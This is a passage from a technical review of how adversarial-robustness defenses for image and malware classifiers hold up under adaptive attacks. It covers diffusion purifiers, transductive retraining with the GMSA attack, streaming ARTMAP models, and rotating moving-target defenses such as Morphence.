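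The retests in the next table used different classifiers and samples of images, so small differences between their results mean little. They include retests from *ADBM* (2024), which proposed its own purifier; *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024); and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025).

| Test of DiffPure or a close variant | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
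|---|---|---|
| Original paper | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened process | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | Exact | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues, average of 50 purifications | Exact | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority of 10 purifications | Exact | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, any of 10 purifications may fail | Exact | 17.19% |
| Liu and Wei, attacker knows the random draws | Fixed random seed | 23.7% |

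BPDA worked against earlier purifiers but gives misleading results on DiffPure. When Du and colleagues combined it with averaging over 20 draws, the defense still scored between 80% and 86%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the attacker cannot treat a diffusion model as doing nothing because, unlike blurring or JPEG compression, it changes the structure even of clean images. Liu and Wei found that purified images were about three times as far from the clean originals as the attacked images were, so any protection diffusion gives does not come from restoring the original picture.

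### How to count a random defense

The lower rows of the table differ mainly in how they treat randomness. Liu and Wei estimated that the purifier's random noise affects the purified image about 170 times as strongly as small changes to the input do. When they fixed the noise so that the attacker faced the same draw that the test would use, a purifier that had scored 71.9% against a plain gradient attack scored 23.7%. Averaging over random draws lowered the score only to 59.3%, because the average direction is a poor guide to the best direction for any one draw.

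Liu and Wei call the 23.7% genuine robustness and attribute the rest to hidden gradients. This distinction helps explain the defense but doesn't determine which score to report. A deployed purifier can use *private randomness*, random choices it makes after the attacker has acted and that the attacker cannot see. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with known noise, which they considered realistic if the attacker learns the random number generator's seed. Randomness does protect against an attacker who cannot learn the seed and has only one attempt.

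Repeated attempts weaken that protection. Suppose an adversarial image fools the classifier in 15% of random purifications. One submission will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore criticised tests that purify each image only once. Kassis and colleagues point out that spammers can resubmit as often as they like, and that even a system that blocks repeated attempts cannot control which random draw it gets. They suggest classifying several purified copies and taking a majority vote, which raised DiffPure's score from 17.19% to 39.45% but multiplies the computation needed for each prediction.

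Careless handling of randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. *DiffAttack* (2023) proposed an attack that adds a loss on partly purified images, and reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues reran it and averaged 50 purifications of each image, accuracy was 61.57%. They attribute such errors to counting an image as broken the first time a random purification fails, which may be bad luck. Their own attack reduced accuracy to 42.75% under the stricter, averaged count, so 46.88% was roughly right for DiffPure even though DiffAttack was much weaker than it seemed.

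### Broken gradients and expensive tests

Exact gradients are easy to get wrong. Kassis and colleagues found faults in all the earlier implementations they examined, including rounding differences that made the gradient calculation use slightly different time steps from the defense. The worst case was MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide it. The guidance is a gradient, so the attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software switches off by default. The attack in the original test therefore had almost no useful information, and the defense's measured accuracy was 92.67%. With the derivatives switched on, accuracy fell to 25.78% by majority vote and 2.73% when a single failed purification counted as a successful attack.

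Du and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy in a purifier that takes 1,500 small noisy steps towards more typical images. They retrained it with smoother activations so that gradients would work properly. The retrained version's accuracy was 49.8% under BPDA and 6.08% under an attack that used exact gradients.

Weak tests persist because strong attacks take so much computing time. Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight graphics cards (GPUs) to attack 1,024 images of the size used in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports spending some 2,000 GPU hours on one attack on a diffusion purifier before abandoning it. A second attack, on a weaker version with nine denoising steps, took two days on two GPUs and reduced that version's worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025),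 which proposes a new purifier, calls the exact gradient of DiffPure impossible to calculate and uses a shortened process, although *ADBM* had computed that gradient a year earlier.

Testers also save money by using fewer images. Kassis and colleagues used 256 per dataset, so a score near 40% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

Croce and colleagues hoped that slow defenses might gain an advantage by requiring even more computation from the attacker than from the defender. The figures from Liu and colleagues make that doubtful. Their week of computation comes to about 1.3 GPU hours per image. That is a lot of computation for a researcher who needs a thousand images, but a real attacker may need only one.

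### Whether the 2022 verdict has held

The finding by Croce and colleagues has held for the defenses that others have checked. Lee and Kim measured 33.48% robust accuracy for ADP, almost the same as Croce and colleagues did, and also found SODEF weaker than its static model. RobustBench lists a larger SODEF model at 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% under the best known attack, which is below the 66.56% of the model it was built on.

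Diffusion purifiers fit the same pattern. They do protect an otherwise undefended classifier, but DiffPure scores only between 40% and 50%, while the best adversarially trained models of the same architecture on RobustBench score about 67% without purification.

The best evidence of improvement comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained the diffusion model itself on attacked images. Under a heavy attack of 200 steps with 20 random draws each, this raised DiffPure's accuracy from 48.93% to 55.76%. With a newer diffusion model and a larger classifier, they reached 69.63%, close to the 70.69% of the best static model of that size. But they measured the 69.63% under a lighter attack, and on the versions where they ran both attacks, the heavier one lowered accuracy by another five to seven points.

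Newer papers have adopted better tests. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) evaluates its purifier with exact gradients, 200 attack steps and 20 random draws. *TARO* (2026) uses an attack from Kassis and colleagues that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels and limits how different the image may look rather than how much each pixel may change. Under this attack, two standard diffusion purifiers scored zero and TARO's purifier scored 90.1%. That figure is self-reported, and it is not comparable with the scores above because they were measured under a different limit.

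## How do you attack a model that retrains on the attack itself?

Croce and colleagues retested defenses that handle one image at a time. A *transductive defense* instead updates its model on the batch of test inputs it must classify. The name comes from transductive learning, in which a model only has to label one particular set of inputs. This makes the attacker's problem unusual, because the defense produces the model to be fooled only after it receives the attack.

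Chen, Wu and colleagues worked out how to test such defenses in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021, presented at ICLR 2022). (This is Jiefeng Chen, not the Chen who proposed the query monitor.) They found that several transductive defenses had little or no robustness of their own, but that one simple form of retraining did help.

### The game

Chen and colleagues describe the test as a game. A single round has four steps:

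1. The defender may train a base model on labelled training data.
2. The attacker receives a batch of clean test images with their labels, changes each image within the agreed limit, and hands over the images without the labels.
3. The defender trains on the changed images and produces a new model.
4. A referee measures the new model's accuracy on those same images.

The attacker knows the base model, the training data and the defender's whole training procedure. Only the defender's private randomness is hidden, such as the random numbers that set the new model's initial weights.

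The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{U'\in N(U)} L_a(F^*,\,U') \quad \text{subject to} \quad F^*\in\arg\min_F L_d(F,\,D,\,U')$$

*D* is the training data, *U* is the clean batch, *N(U)* is the set of batches the attacker may turn it into, and *U′* is the one the attacker chooses. The defender minimises its loss *L_d* to get the model *F\**, and the attacker's loss *L_a* measures how badly that model does against the true labels. This is a *bilevel* problem, meaning that one optimisation contains another. If the defender doesn't train on the batch, *F\** stays fixed and the problem becomes the ordinary search for a harmful perturbation.

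The game favors the attacker in one respect, because the attacker can change every image in the batch. On a shared service, some of those images would come from other people.

### Why ordinary attacks do not work

Gradient attacks struggle when a model retrains on the attacked images, because the loss then depends on those images through a training run, which has no usable derivative. BPDA needs a smoother substitute for such a step, and Chen and colleagues found none for training. Theories that approximate neural network training do not cover training on unlabelled test images.

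The attacked batch helps train the model it has to fool. An attacker can easily find a batch that fools a model trained on some other batch, but once the defender trains on the new batch, the model changes and the perturbations may no longer work. Improving the attack against one model therefore gives little guidance on how to improve it against the next.

The same batch can produce many different models, depending on the defender's private randomness. The attacker can simulate the defender's training, but the simulated model will differ from the real one. An attack that fools one simulated model may exploit a peculiarity of that model and fail against the real one.

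### From the Fixed Point Attack to the Greedy Model Space Attack

Chen and colleagues first adapted an existing method for bilevel problems into what they call the *Fixed Point Attack*. The attacker perturbs the batch to fool the base model, simulates the defender's training on the result, perturbs the clean batch again to fool the new model, and so on. After the last round, the attacker submits whichever batch did the most damage to the model trained on it. Stopping after the first perturbation gives the transferred attack that most papers on test-time defenses had used.

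The attack is weak because each batch targets the previous model. Suppose perturbation A fools the base model, and training on A produces a model that resists A but is vulnerable to B. The attacker then switches to B. If training on B makes the model vulnerable to A again, the attack can alternate between the two indefinitely without fooling the model it faces.

The *Greedy Model Space Attack* (GMSA) keeps every model the simulation has produced and looks for one batch that fools them all. It relies on the fact that adversarial examples often transfer, so an image that fools many related models will probably fool another one. In terms of the mathematics, the attacker stops looking for a batch that fools exactly the model it induces, and looks for one that fools the models induced by a range of similar batches:

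$$\max_{U'}\;\min_{\bar U\in \mathcal{N}(U')} L_a\big(\Gamma(\bar U),\,U'\big)$$

Γ stands for the defender's training procedure and *Ū* for a batch close to *U′*. This looks harder to solve than the original problem, but it no longer requires the same batch to appear in both the attack and the training. GMSA uses the models from the earlier rounds as a rough sample of that range. With models *F*₀ to *F*ᵢ in hand, it maximises either their average loss or the smallest of their losses:

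$$L_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{j=0}^{i}L_a(F_j,U'), \qquad L_{\text{min}}=\min_{0\le j\le i}L_a(F_j,U')$$

The two versions can select different perturbations. Suppose one perturbation of an image causes losses of 9, 9 and 0 on three models, and another causes a loss of 4 on each. The average version selects the first, because its average loss is 6 rather than 4, even though it has no effect on the third model. The minimum version selects the second, because its minimum loss is 4 rather than 0. If the defender's next model resembles the third, only the second perturbation is likely to work.

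Both versions take a lot of computation because each round requires a simulated run of the defender's training, and the search for perturbations takes longer as models accumulate. Chen and colleagues usually ran ten rounds.

### What happened to the defenses

Chen and colleagues tried these attacks on defenses that learn in different ways. *Runtime masking and cleansing* (RMC), which Yi-Hsuan Wu and colleagues proposed in 2020, stores training images and adversarial versions of them. When a test image arrives, RMC finds the 1,024 stored examples most similar to it and trains on those, but not on the test image itself, before answering. It then keeps the updated model for the next image.

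Dent returns to its original model after each batch. Chen and colleagues also turned an existing method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), into a defense. DANN learns from labelled training images and the unlabelled test batch together, and is trained to represent the two similarly. They trained a new DANN model from scratch for every attacked batch.

The table gives robust accuracy. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the perturbation limit was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. "Static" is the starting model's accuracy under AutoAttack with no updates. The Dent row shows the strongest of seven starting models.

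| Defense and starting model | Data | Static | AutoAttack, transferred | Fixed Point | GMSA, average | GMSA, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary | MNIST | 0.00% | 97.70% | 0.60% | 0.50% | 1.10% |
| RMC, ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 0.00% | 94.20% | 8.50% | 8.00% | 8.10% |
| RMC, adversarially trained | MNIST | 87.70% | 95.70% | 59.50% | 61.40% | 58.80% |
| RMC, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | 44.30% | 77.90% | 40.80% | 42.50% | 39.60% |
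| Dent, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | 58.00% | 64.40% | 59.30% | 59.60% | 59.60% |
| DANN, ordinary | MNIST | 0.00% | 97.59% | 96.81% | 79.37% | 6.17% |
| DANN, ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 0.00% | 66.61% | 53.98% | 5.53% | 8.56% |

RMC had almost no robustness when it started from an ordinary model. When it started from an adversarially trained model, it lowered robust accuracy by almost 30 points on MNIST. The loss on CIFAR-10 was much smaller, but it appeared again when Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment five times. RMC's robust accuracy under GMSA averaged about 39%, compared with 43.6% for the static model.

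Dent's result has a different explanation. Wang and colleagues had reported gains of more than 20 points when they applied AutoAttack directly to the model while it adapted. For the model in the table, accuracy under that test was 78.80%. It fell to 64.40% under attacks transferred from the static model, and an attack that Chen and colleagues designed for Dent removed most of the remaining gain. Because Dent rewards confidence, they searched for perturbations that made the static model very confident in a wrong label. They ran 14 searches per image and kept the most confident mistake.

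Across the seven models, Dent's advantage over the static versions ranged from 2.4 points to slightly below zero. These figures may overstate Dent's advantage, because the static scores came from AutoAttack and the Dent scores from other attacks. GMSA did no better against Dent than an ordinary gradient attack with the same loss function, so in this case the choice of loss mattered more than simulating Dent's updates.

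DANN's results on MNIST show why a tester should run both versions of GMSA. DANN withstood the Fixed Point Attack almost completely and kept 79.37% accuracy under the average version of GMSA, but the minimum version reduced its accuracy to 6.17%. A tester who ran only the first two attacks would have reported a successful defense against two attacks designed for transductive models.

### A defense with a mathematical guarantee

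Chen and colleagues also tested URejectron, which Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2020. It trains a second model to tell training images from incoming ones, and declines to classify inputs that look too different from the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this approach limits both mistakes and unnecessary rejections, even when the attacker can change the inputs in any way. The proof applies to learners with bounded VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a learner is.

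On photographs of traffic signs, a deep network with URejectron worked as expected against one standard gradient attack, but it accepted images that another had invisibly altered and misclassified many of them. It also rejected every image in a set that Chen and colleagues had made slightly brighter, although the underlying classifier labelled 98.90% of them correctly. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the brightened images, because it only limits rejections of unaltered ones. These failures are consistent with the theorem, but they show that it guarantees little about deep networks in ordinary use.

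*Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2024), later work by an overlapping group, tested URejectron with a version of GMSA aimed at its rejection step. URejectron scored 72.1% on MNIST and 14.5% on CIFAR-10. Its best setting on CIFAR-10 effectively switched rejection off, and other settings left it with almost no robustness.

### Retraining with private randomness

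One defense that survived was *transductive adversarial training*, in which the defender responds to each batch by training a new model from scratch on attacked training images, using fresh random numbers. To attack it, Chen and colleagues trained ten such models with different random numbers and used GMSA to find perturbations that fooled them together. They then independently trained another model and tested whether the perturbations fooled it too.

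On CIFAR-10, a static adversarially trained model had a robust accuracy of 45.29%, while the model that retrains on the attack had 54.12% under the strongest attack, the average version of GMSA. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 86.61% and 94.27%. Under the other attacks, the CIFAR-10 defense's accuracy ranged from 57.77% for the minimum version of GMSA to 72.12% for transferred AutoAttack.

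The improvement probably does not come from learning about the attack. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Two Heads are Better than One*, an earlier version of the 2024 paper, by training similar models with and without the test batch. They also let the model decline an image when a small change would alter the predicted label. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| | Test batch not used in training | Test batch used in training |
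|---|---|---|
| Model must answer | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| Model may decline | 72.5% | 73.9% |

When declining was not an option, training on the test batch made no difference to accuracy on CIFAR-10 and lowered it from 93.5% to 90.0% on MNIST. The defender's advantage seems to come mainly from using a model the attacker has never seen. An attacker who knows a static model can search for its particular mistakes, but one who faces a new random model has to find the smaller set of mistakes that most such models share.

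*Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the Chen paper, supports the same conclusion. Its defense combined fresh adversarial training with a step from DANN that matched the internal representations of training and test images. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 41.06% to 53.53%. The simpler defense in the later paper reached a similar accuracy without the matching step, though the two experiments used different networks.

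#### How strong the evidence is

No stronger attack on transductive adversarial training appears to have been published since. Palumbo and colleagues list the defense's score as 54.1% in their 2024 comparison, but they took that figure from the original paper and did not attack the defense again. Few people have much reason to try, because every round of GMSA requires training a network, and Palumbo and colleagues call the evaluation of their own related defense "extremely computationally expensive". The lack of a stronger published attack is therefore only weak evidence that the defense is robust.

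An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defense. The earlier version of the Chen paper describes an attack on DANN that left the attacker's own simulated model with 10.97% accuracy on MNIST. The defender trained on the same images with different random numbers and got 79.37%. This gap does not show that private randomness gave strong protection, because some models from earlier rounds of the simulation also kept up to 71.28% accuracy on those images. The attack had not fooled all the models the attacker already had, and the minimum version of GMSA, which concentrates on the most resistant one, later broke the defense.

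Transductive adversarial training has withstood both versions of the attack, but the attacker had only ten models to learn from. An attacker with a hundred might find more of the mistakes that such models share. A larger sample would also show whether the 54.12% is close to a floor or would fall further.

The score also counts only one submission of each image, and resubmission may weaken this defense as it weakens random purifiers. In the earlier version of the paper, five repetitions of two related defenses gave similar overall scores on the same attacked images. But the repetitions could have made mistakes on different images, so an attacker might still gain from resubmitting.

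The defense is also impractical for most purposes. The defender trained for 110 passes over the CIFAR-10 training set to classify one batch. Palumbo and colleagues consider transductive training suitable only where predictions can be delayed, and suggest spreading the computation over a batch about as large as the training set. Even with that much training, the defense's 54.12% is well below the scores of the best static models, although those use much larger networks. Nobody has shown that the larger networks would gain as much from retraining.

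#### Adding the option to decline

Palumbo and colleagues built on this result with TLDR, the defense in the lower right corner of the table above. With a larger network, TLDR reached 81.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.1% for the best static model they cite. The two figures measure different things, because a static model has to label every image correctly, while TLDR is also counted as successful when it declines an attacked image. Declining a clean image counts as an error.

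Tests by Palumbo and colleagues also show that a poor choice of loss function can easily weaken an attack built for transductive defenses. GMSA with its usual loss left the smaller version of TLDR with 85.3% accuracy, so it was a weaker attack than transferred AutoAttack, which left 75.6%. The usual loss does not discourage perturbations that the defense will reject. When they added a term that favoured images far from the decision boundary, accuracy fell to 73.9%.

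#### What theory adds

A defender who moves last cannot do worse in principle, because it can always ignore the batch and use a fixed model. In the notation of the game,

$$\max_{U'}\min_F L(F,U') \;\le\; \min_F\max_{U'} L(F,U')$$

On the left side of the inequality, the defender picks a model after seeing the attacked batch, while on the right it must commit to one beforehand. We can conclude little about real defenses from this inequality, because the best model on the left depends on the true labels, which the defender does not have.

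The earlier version therefore constructs a problem in which waiting helps a defender who has no test labels. The data form two overlapping clouds of points in a high-dimensional space, one for each label, with too few training examples to locate the boundary accurately. For any number ν between 0 and 1/3, some version of this problem gives every fixed classifier an error rate of at least (1 − ν)/2 under attack, which is hardly better than tossing a coin when ν is small. A transductive defender can keep its error rate at or below ν.

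It does so by building two classifiers when the attacked point arrives, one that assigns the point firmly to the first class and one that assigns it firmly to the second. The defender tests both on held-out training examples and uses the one that makes fewer mistakes. That classifier may be poor on other points, but it only has to be right about this one. The result proves that learning from an attacked input can help, but it does not show that this is true for photographs, and none of the image defenses above works this way.

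### Choices that change the score in longer games

A deployed defense handles many batches, so a tester has to decide what happens between them. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier papers often left these decisions unstated.

The choice of attack depends partly on whether the defender's intermediate states leak, meaning that the attacker can see the updated model after each round. If they don't, the attacker has to simulate the updates with its own random numbers. The original RMC paper included one test with leaking, in which the attacker saw the model after 100 images and used an ordinary gradient attack on the next image. RMC+, an extended version that also refreshes its store of adversarial examples, did well in that test. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained model, RMC+ kept 81.50% accuracy.

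The minimum version of GMSA reduced this to 23.50%. The original attack fell short because it used only the current model, and the defense updates once more before it answers. An attacker has to anticipate that update as well.

The same change of attack lowered the ordinary RMC from 34.80% to 16.80%. Without leaking, the corresponding figure in the table above is 39.60%. The comparison is rough because the test with leaking always attacked the 101st image in a sequence, while the other attacked 1,000 images in a row. Still, it suggests that the figures without leaking favour the defender.

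The tester must also decide who orders the inputs. Most tests batch the images in the order they come. An attacker who can wait may collect many images and group them in the most harmful way. Chen and colleagues tried this on Dent by perturbing up to 256 images at a time, sorting them by label and sending them in batches of 128.

Sorting erased Dent's small advantage and lowered its robust accuracy below that of the static version on all seven models, by 2.5 to 7.7 points. The strongest model dropped from 58.00% to 50.30%. A likely reason is that Dent's training objective rewards predictions spread evenly over all ten classes. This suits a mixed batch, but a sorted batch contains only about half of the classes, so the objective pushes some correct predictions towards wrong labels.

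Defenses also differ in whether they carry their updates forward. Dent starts each batch from the same model, so the attacker can repeat the one-round attack. RMC keeps its updates, so the outcome for one image depends on all the images before it. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) notes that attackers can also exploit this dependence by using some inputs to influence how the model treats later ones.

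Transductive adversarial training avoids most of these complications because it starts from scratch every time. Seeing an old model would only give the attacker one more example of what it can already train itself. For the other defenses, a robustness score means little unless the tester reports what leaked, who chose the order and what the defense remembered. The main results from Chen and colleagues assume no leaks and a natural order. Both assumptions help the defender, so an unfairly strong attacker probably doesn't explain the failures in those results.

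### Old attacks on models that learn from a stream

Out-of-date attacks cause a related problem for models that learn continuously from labelled data. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues, 2026) studies a type of neural network that sees each training example once and then discards it. Fuzzy ARTMAP sorts inputs into categories, each covering a box-shaped region and belonging to one label. It learns a new example by stretching an existing box or creating another one, so the boundaries between labels keep moving during training.

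Cairns and colleagues compared two ways of adding adversarial examples to the stream. In the *offline* method, they trained a model on clean data, generated all the adversarial examples against it, and continued training on those examples. In the *online* method, they generated each example against the current model. The offline examples gradually become stale because training moves the boundaries they were designed to cross.

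They then tested the finished models with attacks transferred from a separate image classifier, and with direct attacks that used a loss function adapted to how ARTMAP chooses a category. The table gives robust accuracy averaged over perturbation limits from 0.05 to 0.35. It covers only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Data | Attack | No adversarial training | Offline | Online |
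|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS (handwritten digits) | Transferred | 48.4% | 63.8% | 57.3% |
| USPS (handwritten digits) | Direct | 21.7% | 12.6% | 25.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Transferred | 79.8% | 82.1% | 79.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Direct | 24.4% | 14.9% | 34.0% |

Offline training ranked first against transferred attacks on both datasets, but last against direct attacks. The offline models had learned to resist perturbations aimed at boundaries that no longer existed. This gave them some protection against attacks crafted on an unrelated classifier, but left them more exposed than an undefended model to an attacker who knew where the new boundaries were.

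On two other datasets, MNIST and a collection of handwritten letters, online training with fresh examples also scored lower under direct attack than no adversarial training. The best method on all four datasets generated examples online, trained only on those that fooled the current model, and started with small perturbations before moving to larger ones. It reached 28.2% on USPS.

Training can also make a signal used to detect attacks misleading. ARTMAP gives each input a match score that reflects how well it fits its category. Before adversarial training on USPS, attacked images tended to have lower match scores than clean ones, so a low score was a useful sign of an attack. After the model trained on the examples that had fooled it, the chance that a random attacked image scored lower than a random clean one fell from 72% to 38%, so a detector tuned on the earlier model would have done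 worse than guessing.

Cairns and colleagues conclude that testers should attack the final deployed model rather than rely on attacks made for an earlier one. This rule is easy to follow for their own models, which stop learning before the test begins. It is not enough when the attack itself triggers the next update, because the tester then also has to simulate that update, as GMSA does.

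## Do rotating models and query monitors hold up when the attacker adjusts to them?

Training a new network for every batch takes too long for most services. Moving-target defenses avoid this by preparing replacement models in advance, and query monitors avoid it by leaving the classifier unchanged. Both defend mainly against attackers who have to learn about the model by querying it. In retests, attackers who adjust to these defenses usually get through, though they may need more queries.

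### How Morphence rotates its models

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Morphence*, describe the original version of the best-known rotating defense. It starts from one trained base model and builds a pool of ten models in three steps:

1. It copies the base model ten times and adds random noise to each copy's parameters, which shifts the decision boundaries.
2. It retrains each copy on a differently altered version of the training images, for example rotated or shifted ones. This restores the accuracy lost in the first step and helps to keep the copies different.
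3. It adversarially trains some of the copies (five for MNIST, eight or nine for CIFAR-10). The others stay accurate on ordinary images.

Morphence's scheduler runs every query through all ten models in a pool and returns the most confident model's answer. After 1,000 queries, the pool expires and Morphence switches to another it has already built.

The pools cannot expire faster than the defender can replace them. If *K* pools are waiting, a query takes time *T_q* and building a pool takes *T_n*, the number of queries *Q* that each pool serves must satisfy

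$$K\,Q\,T_q > T_n$$

Suppose a pool takes an hour to build, five are waiting, and each query takes a tenth of a second. Each pool then has to serve more than 7,200 queries, and one attacker could send most of them.

Amich and Eshete compared Morphence with a fixed, adversarially trained model. The table gives their robust accuracy. For CIFAR-10, each Morphence pool had nine adversarially trained models. FGSM takes a single gradient step, C&W searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and SPSA estimates a gradient from queries. In the last two rows, the attacker trained an imitation of the defense on its outputs and attacked the imitation.

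| Attack | Attacker's access | MNIST, fixed | MNIST, Morphence | CIFAR-10, fixed | CIFAR-10, Morphence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.17% | 99.04% | 75.37% | 82.65% |
| FGSM | Base model | 42.38% | 71.43% | 36.62% | 38.78% |
| C&W | Base model | 0.00% | 97.75% | 1.34% | 40.91% |
| SPSA | Queries | 59.43% | 97.77% | 59.08% | 62.83% |
| FGSM on an imitation | Queries | 72.75% | 74.06% | 39.26% | 40.81% |
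| C&W on an imitation | Queries | 98.63% | 98.82% | 54.72% | 55.03% |

The most striking gains, in the C&W row, probably come from an uneven comparison. The attacker knew the base model completely but never saw the pool, so Morphence faced only transferred attacks. The fixed model's score of zero suggests the attack ran on that model directly. C&W also stops at the smallest change that fools one model, and such a change often fails on another.

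Under the other four attacks, Morphence gained less than four points on CIFAR-10. SPSA was probably too weak to reveal much, since an undefended CIFAR-10 model kept 38.96% accuracy under it even though the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3, roughly ten times the usual limit of 8/255. None of the five attackers built practice pools with Morphence's own method, which would be the natural counterpart of the simulated retraining in GMSA.

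### Why shared weaknesses defeat rotation

Rotation works only if an attack on one model fails on the next. Amich and Eshete tested this by using SPSA to find adversarial examples against the first pool of models and replaying them against the next four pools. On MNIST, about 87% of the examples that fooled the first pool stopped working. On CIFAR-10, only about 21% did, so an attacker could reuse nearly four out of five.

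The models within a pool also shared many weaknesses. For each pair of models, Amich and Eshete measured the share of adversarial examples fooling one that also fooled the other. In CIFAR-10 pools without adversarial training, the average share for SPSA was 84% when all the models were retrained on the same images. Altering the images differently for each model lowered it only to 78%. For FGSM, the averages were 95% and 86%.

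An earlier design, later named DeepMTD, seemed to have less trouble with transfer. Song, Yan and Tan (2019) proposed it in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, with driver-assistance systems in mind. If a manufacturer installs the same model in every car, an attacker can extract it from one car and design road-sign stickers that fool every car. With DeepMTD, each car makes its own models after deployment by perturbing and retraining the factory model while its computer is idle. An embedded computer produced 20 road-sign models in about 45 minutes. The car uses the majority's answer and treats disagreement among the models as a sign of attack.

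Song and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the factory model and its training data but not the random numbers used to perturb it. Between 7% and 17% of the attacks on the factory model also fooled a newly trained one. But these were C&W attacks set to make the smallest possible change, and more attacks transferred when Song and colleagues allowed larger changes on CIFAR-10. An attacker who expects rotation would choose an attack that transfers well, so the low rates are weak evidence of how well rotation would work against that attacker.

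### What Ares found

*Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) tested a defense that switched between models during the attack. The framework treats attacker and defender as reinforcement-learning agents, programs that can learn from rewards which action to take. In the reported runs, however, neither agent learned. The defender answered each query with a randomly chosen model from its set, and the attacker took one gradient step per round, using the gradient of the model that had answered. The attacker had 20 rounds to make the defense misclassify a CIFAR-10 image.

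| Models in the defense | Average rounds until the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 2.2 to 2.4 |
| Three ordinary models | 4.6 |
| One ordinary and one adversarially trained, same architecture | 5.5 to 5.8 |
| One adversarially trained model | 8.1 to 8.5 |
| Three adversarially trained models | 9.7 |

Rotating among three adversarially trained models delayed the attacker by a little over one round, which is within the margin of error. Adding an ordinary model to an adversarially trained one made the defense weaker, because the ordinary model was usually the first to fail. The averages measure delay only for successful attacks, so they exclude the images on which the defense held for all 20 rounds.

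Ahmed and colleagues blame the similarity of the models' gradients. They compared the directions in which attacks on two different architectures changed an image. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the results ranged from 0.83 to 0.97. A step that helps the attacker against one model therefore usually helps against the next, so switching models hardly disturbs the search. Each comparison used a single image, which is weak evidence, but the results fit the high transfer rates inside Morphence's pools. Ahmed and colleagues suggest training the models to have different gradients. They had not yet tested this, and they note that other researchers had already broken ensembles trained to be diverse.

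### Rotating malware detectors

The broadest retest is Rashid and Such's *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*. They tested DeepMTD, Morphence, MTDeep and their own StratDef. The last two calculate how often to use each of their models. For comparison, they included two voting systems and an adversarially trained network, none of which changes over time.

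The detectors read a list of yes-or-no features, such as which system functions a program calls. The attacker changes the features of a malicious program until the detector labels it harmless, using only changes that should leave the program working. Two of the datasets, DREBIN and AndroZoo, contain Android apps. The third, SLEIPNIR, contains Windows programs, and there the attacker could add features but not remove any. Rashid and Such altered only the feature lists, whereas a real attacker would also have to rebuild the programs.

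They considered a black-box attacker, who sees only the detector's answers, and a gray-box attacker, who also has its training data. Neither knows that the detector changes. Both tried two methods. In the transfer attack, the attacker trained four different kinds of substitute model and submitted only samples that fooled at least three of them. In the query attack, the attacker copied features from harmless programs into the malware until the detector accepted it, using at most 500 queries.

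| Data | Black-box transfer attack, highest evasion rate | Black-box query attack, average | Black-box query attack, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (Android) | 96.3% | 72% | 99% |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 96.1% | 90.3% | 100% |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 42.3% | 69% | 91% |

The averages include static defenses. Rashid and Such also calculate the transfer rates only over samples that had already fooled the substitute models, so a rate of 96.3% does not mean that the attacker could disguise 96.3% of all malware. Access to the training data did not consistently help the transfer attack, apparently because substitutes trained on the detector's outputs imitated it better.

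Two of the four moving-target defenses, MTDeep and DeepMTD, gave nearly constant answers, because MTDeep's calculation settled on a single model and DeepMTD makes new models only when the system is idle. They were also the weakest of the four. Morphence and StratDef did better in some tests. On the Windows data, transfer attacks evaded Morphence only about 1% of the time on average, and on AndroZoo the black-box transfer attack almost never evaded StratDef. The query attacks succeeded much more often in both cases.

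Rashid and Such also resubmitted each successful sample 100 times. Against Morphence, every resubmission succeeded, but Morphence keeps each pool of models for 1,000 queries, so the same pool could easily have handled all 100. Against StratDef, which can choose a different model for each query, transferred samples succeeded again at average rates ranging from 53% on the Windows data to 95% on DREBIN.

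An attacker can estimate Morphence's query budget by repeatedly submitting the same input and noting when the answer changes. Knowing the budget, the attacker can plan to finish before the model pool expires, and so effectively faces a fixed model. Rashid and Such therefore recommend changing models on a schedule that users cannot control. They also suggest combining rotation with a query monitor, because a rotating defense cannot detect an ongoing attack.

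### How query monitors work, and how attackers got past them

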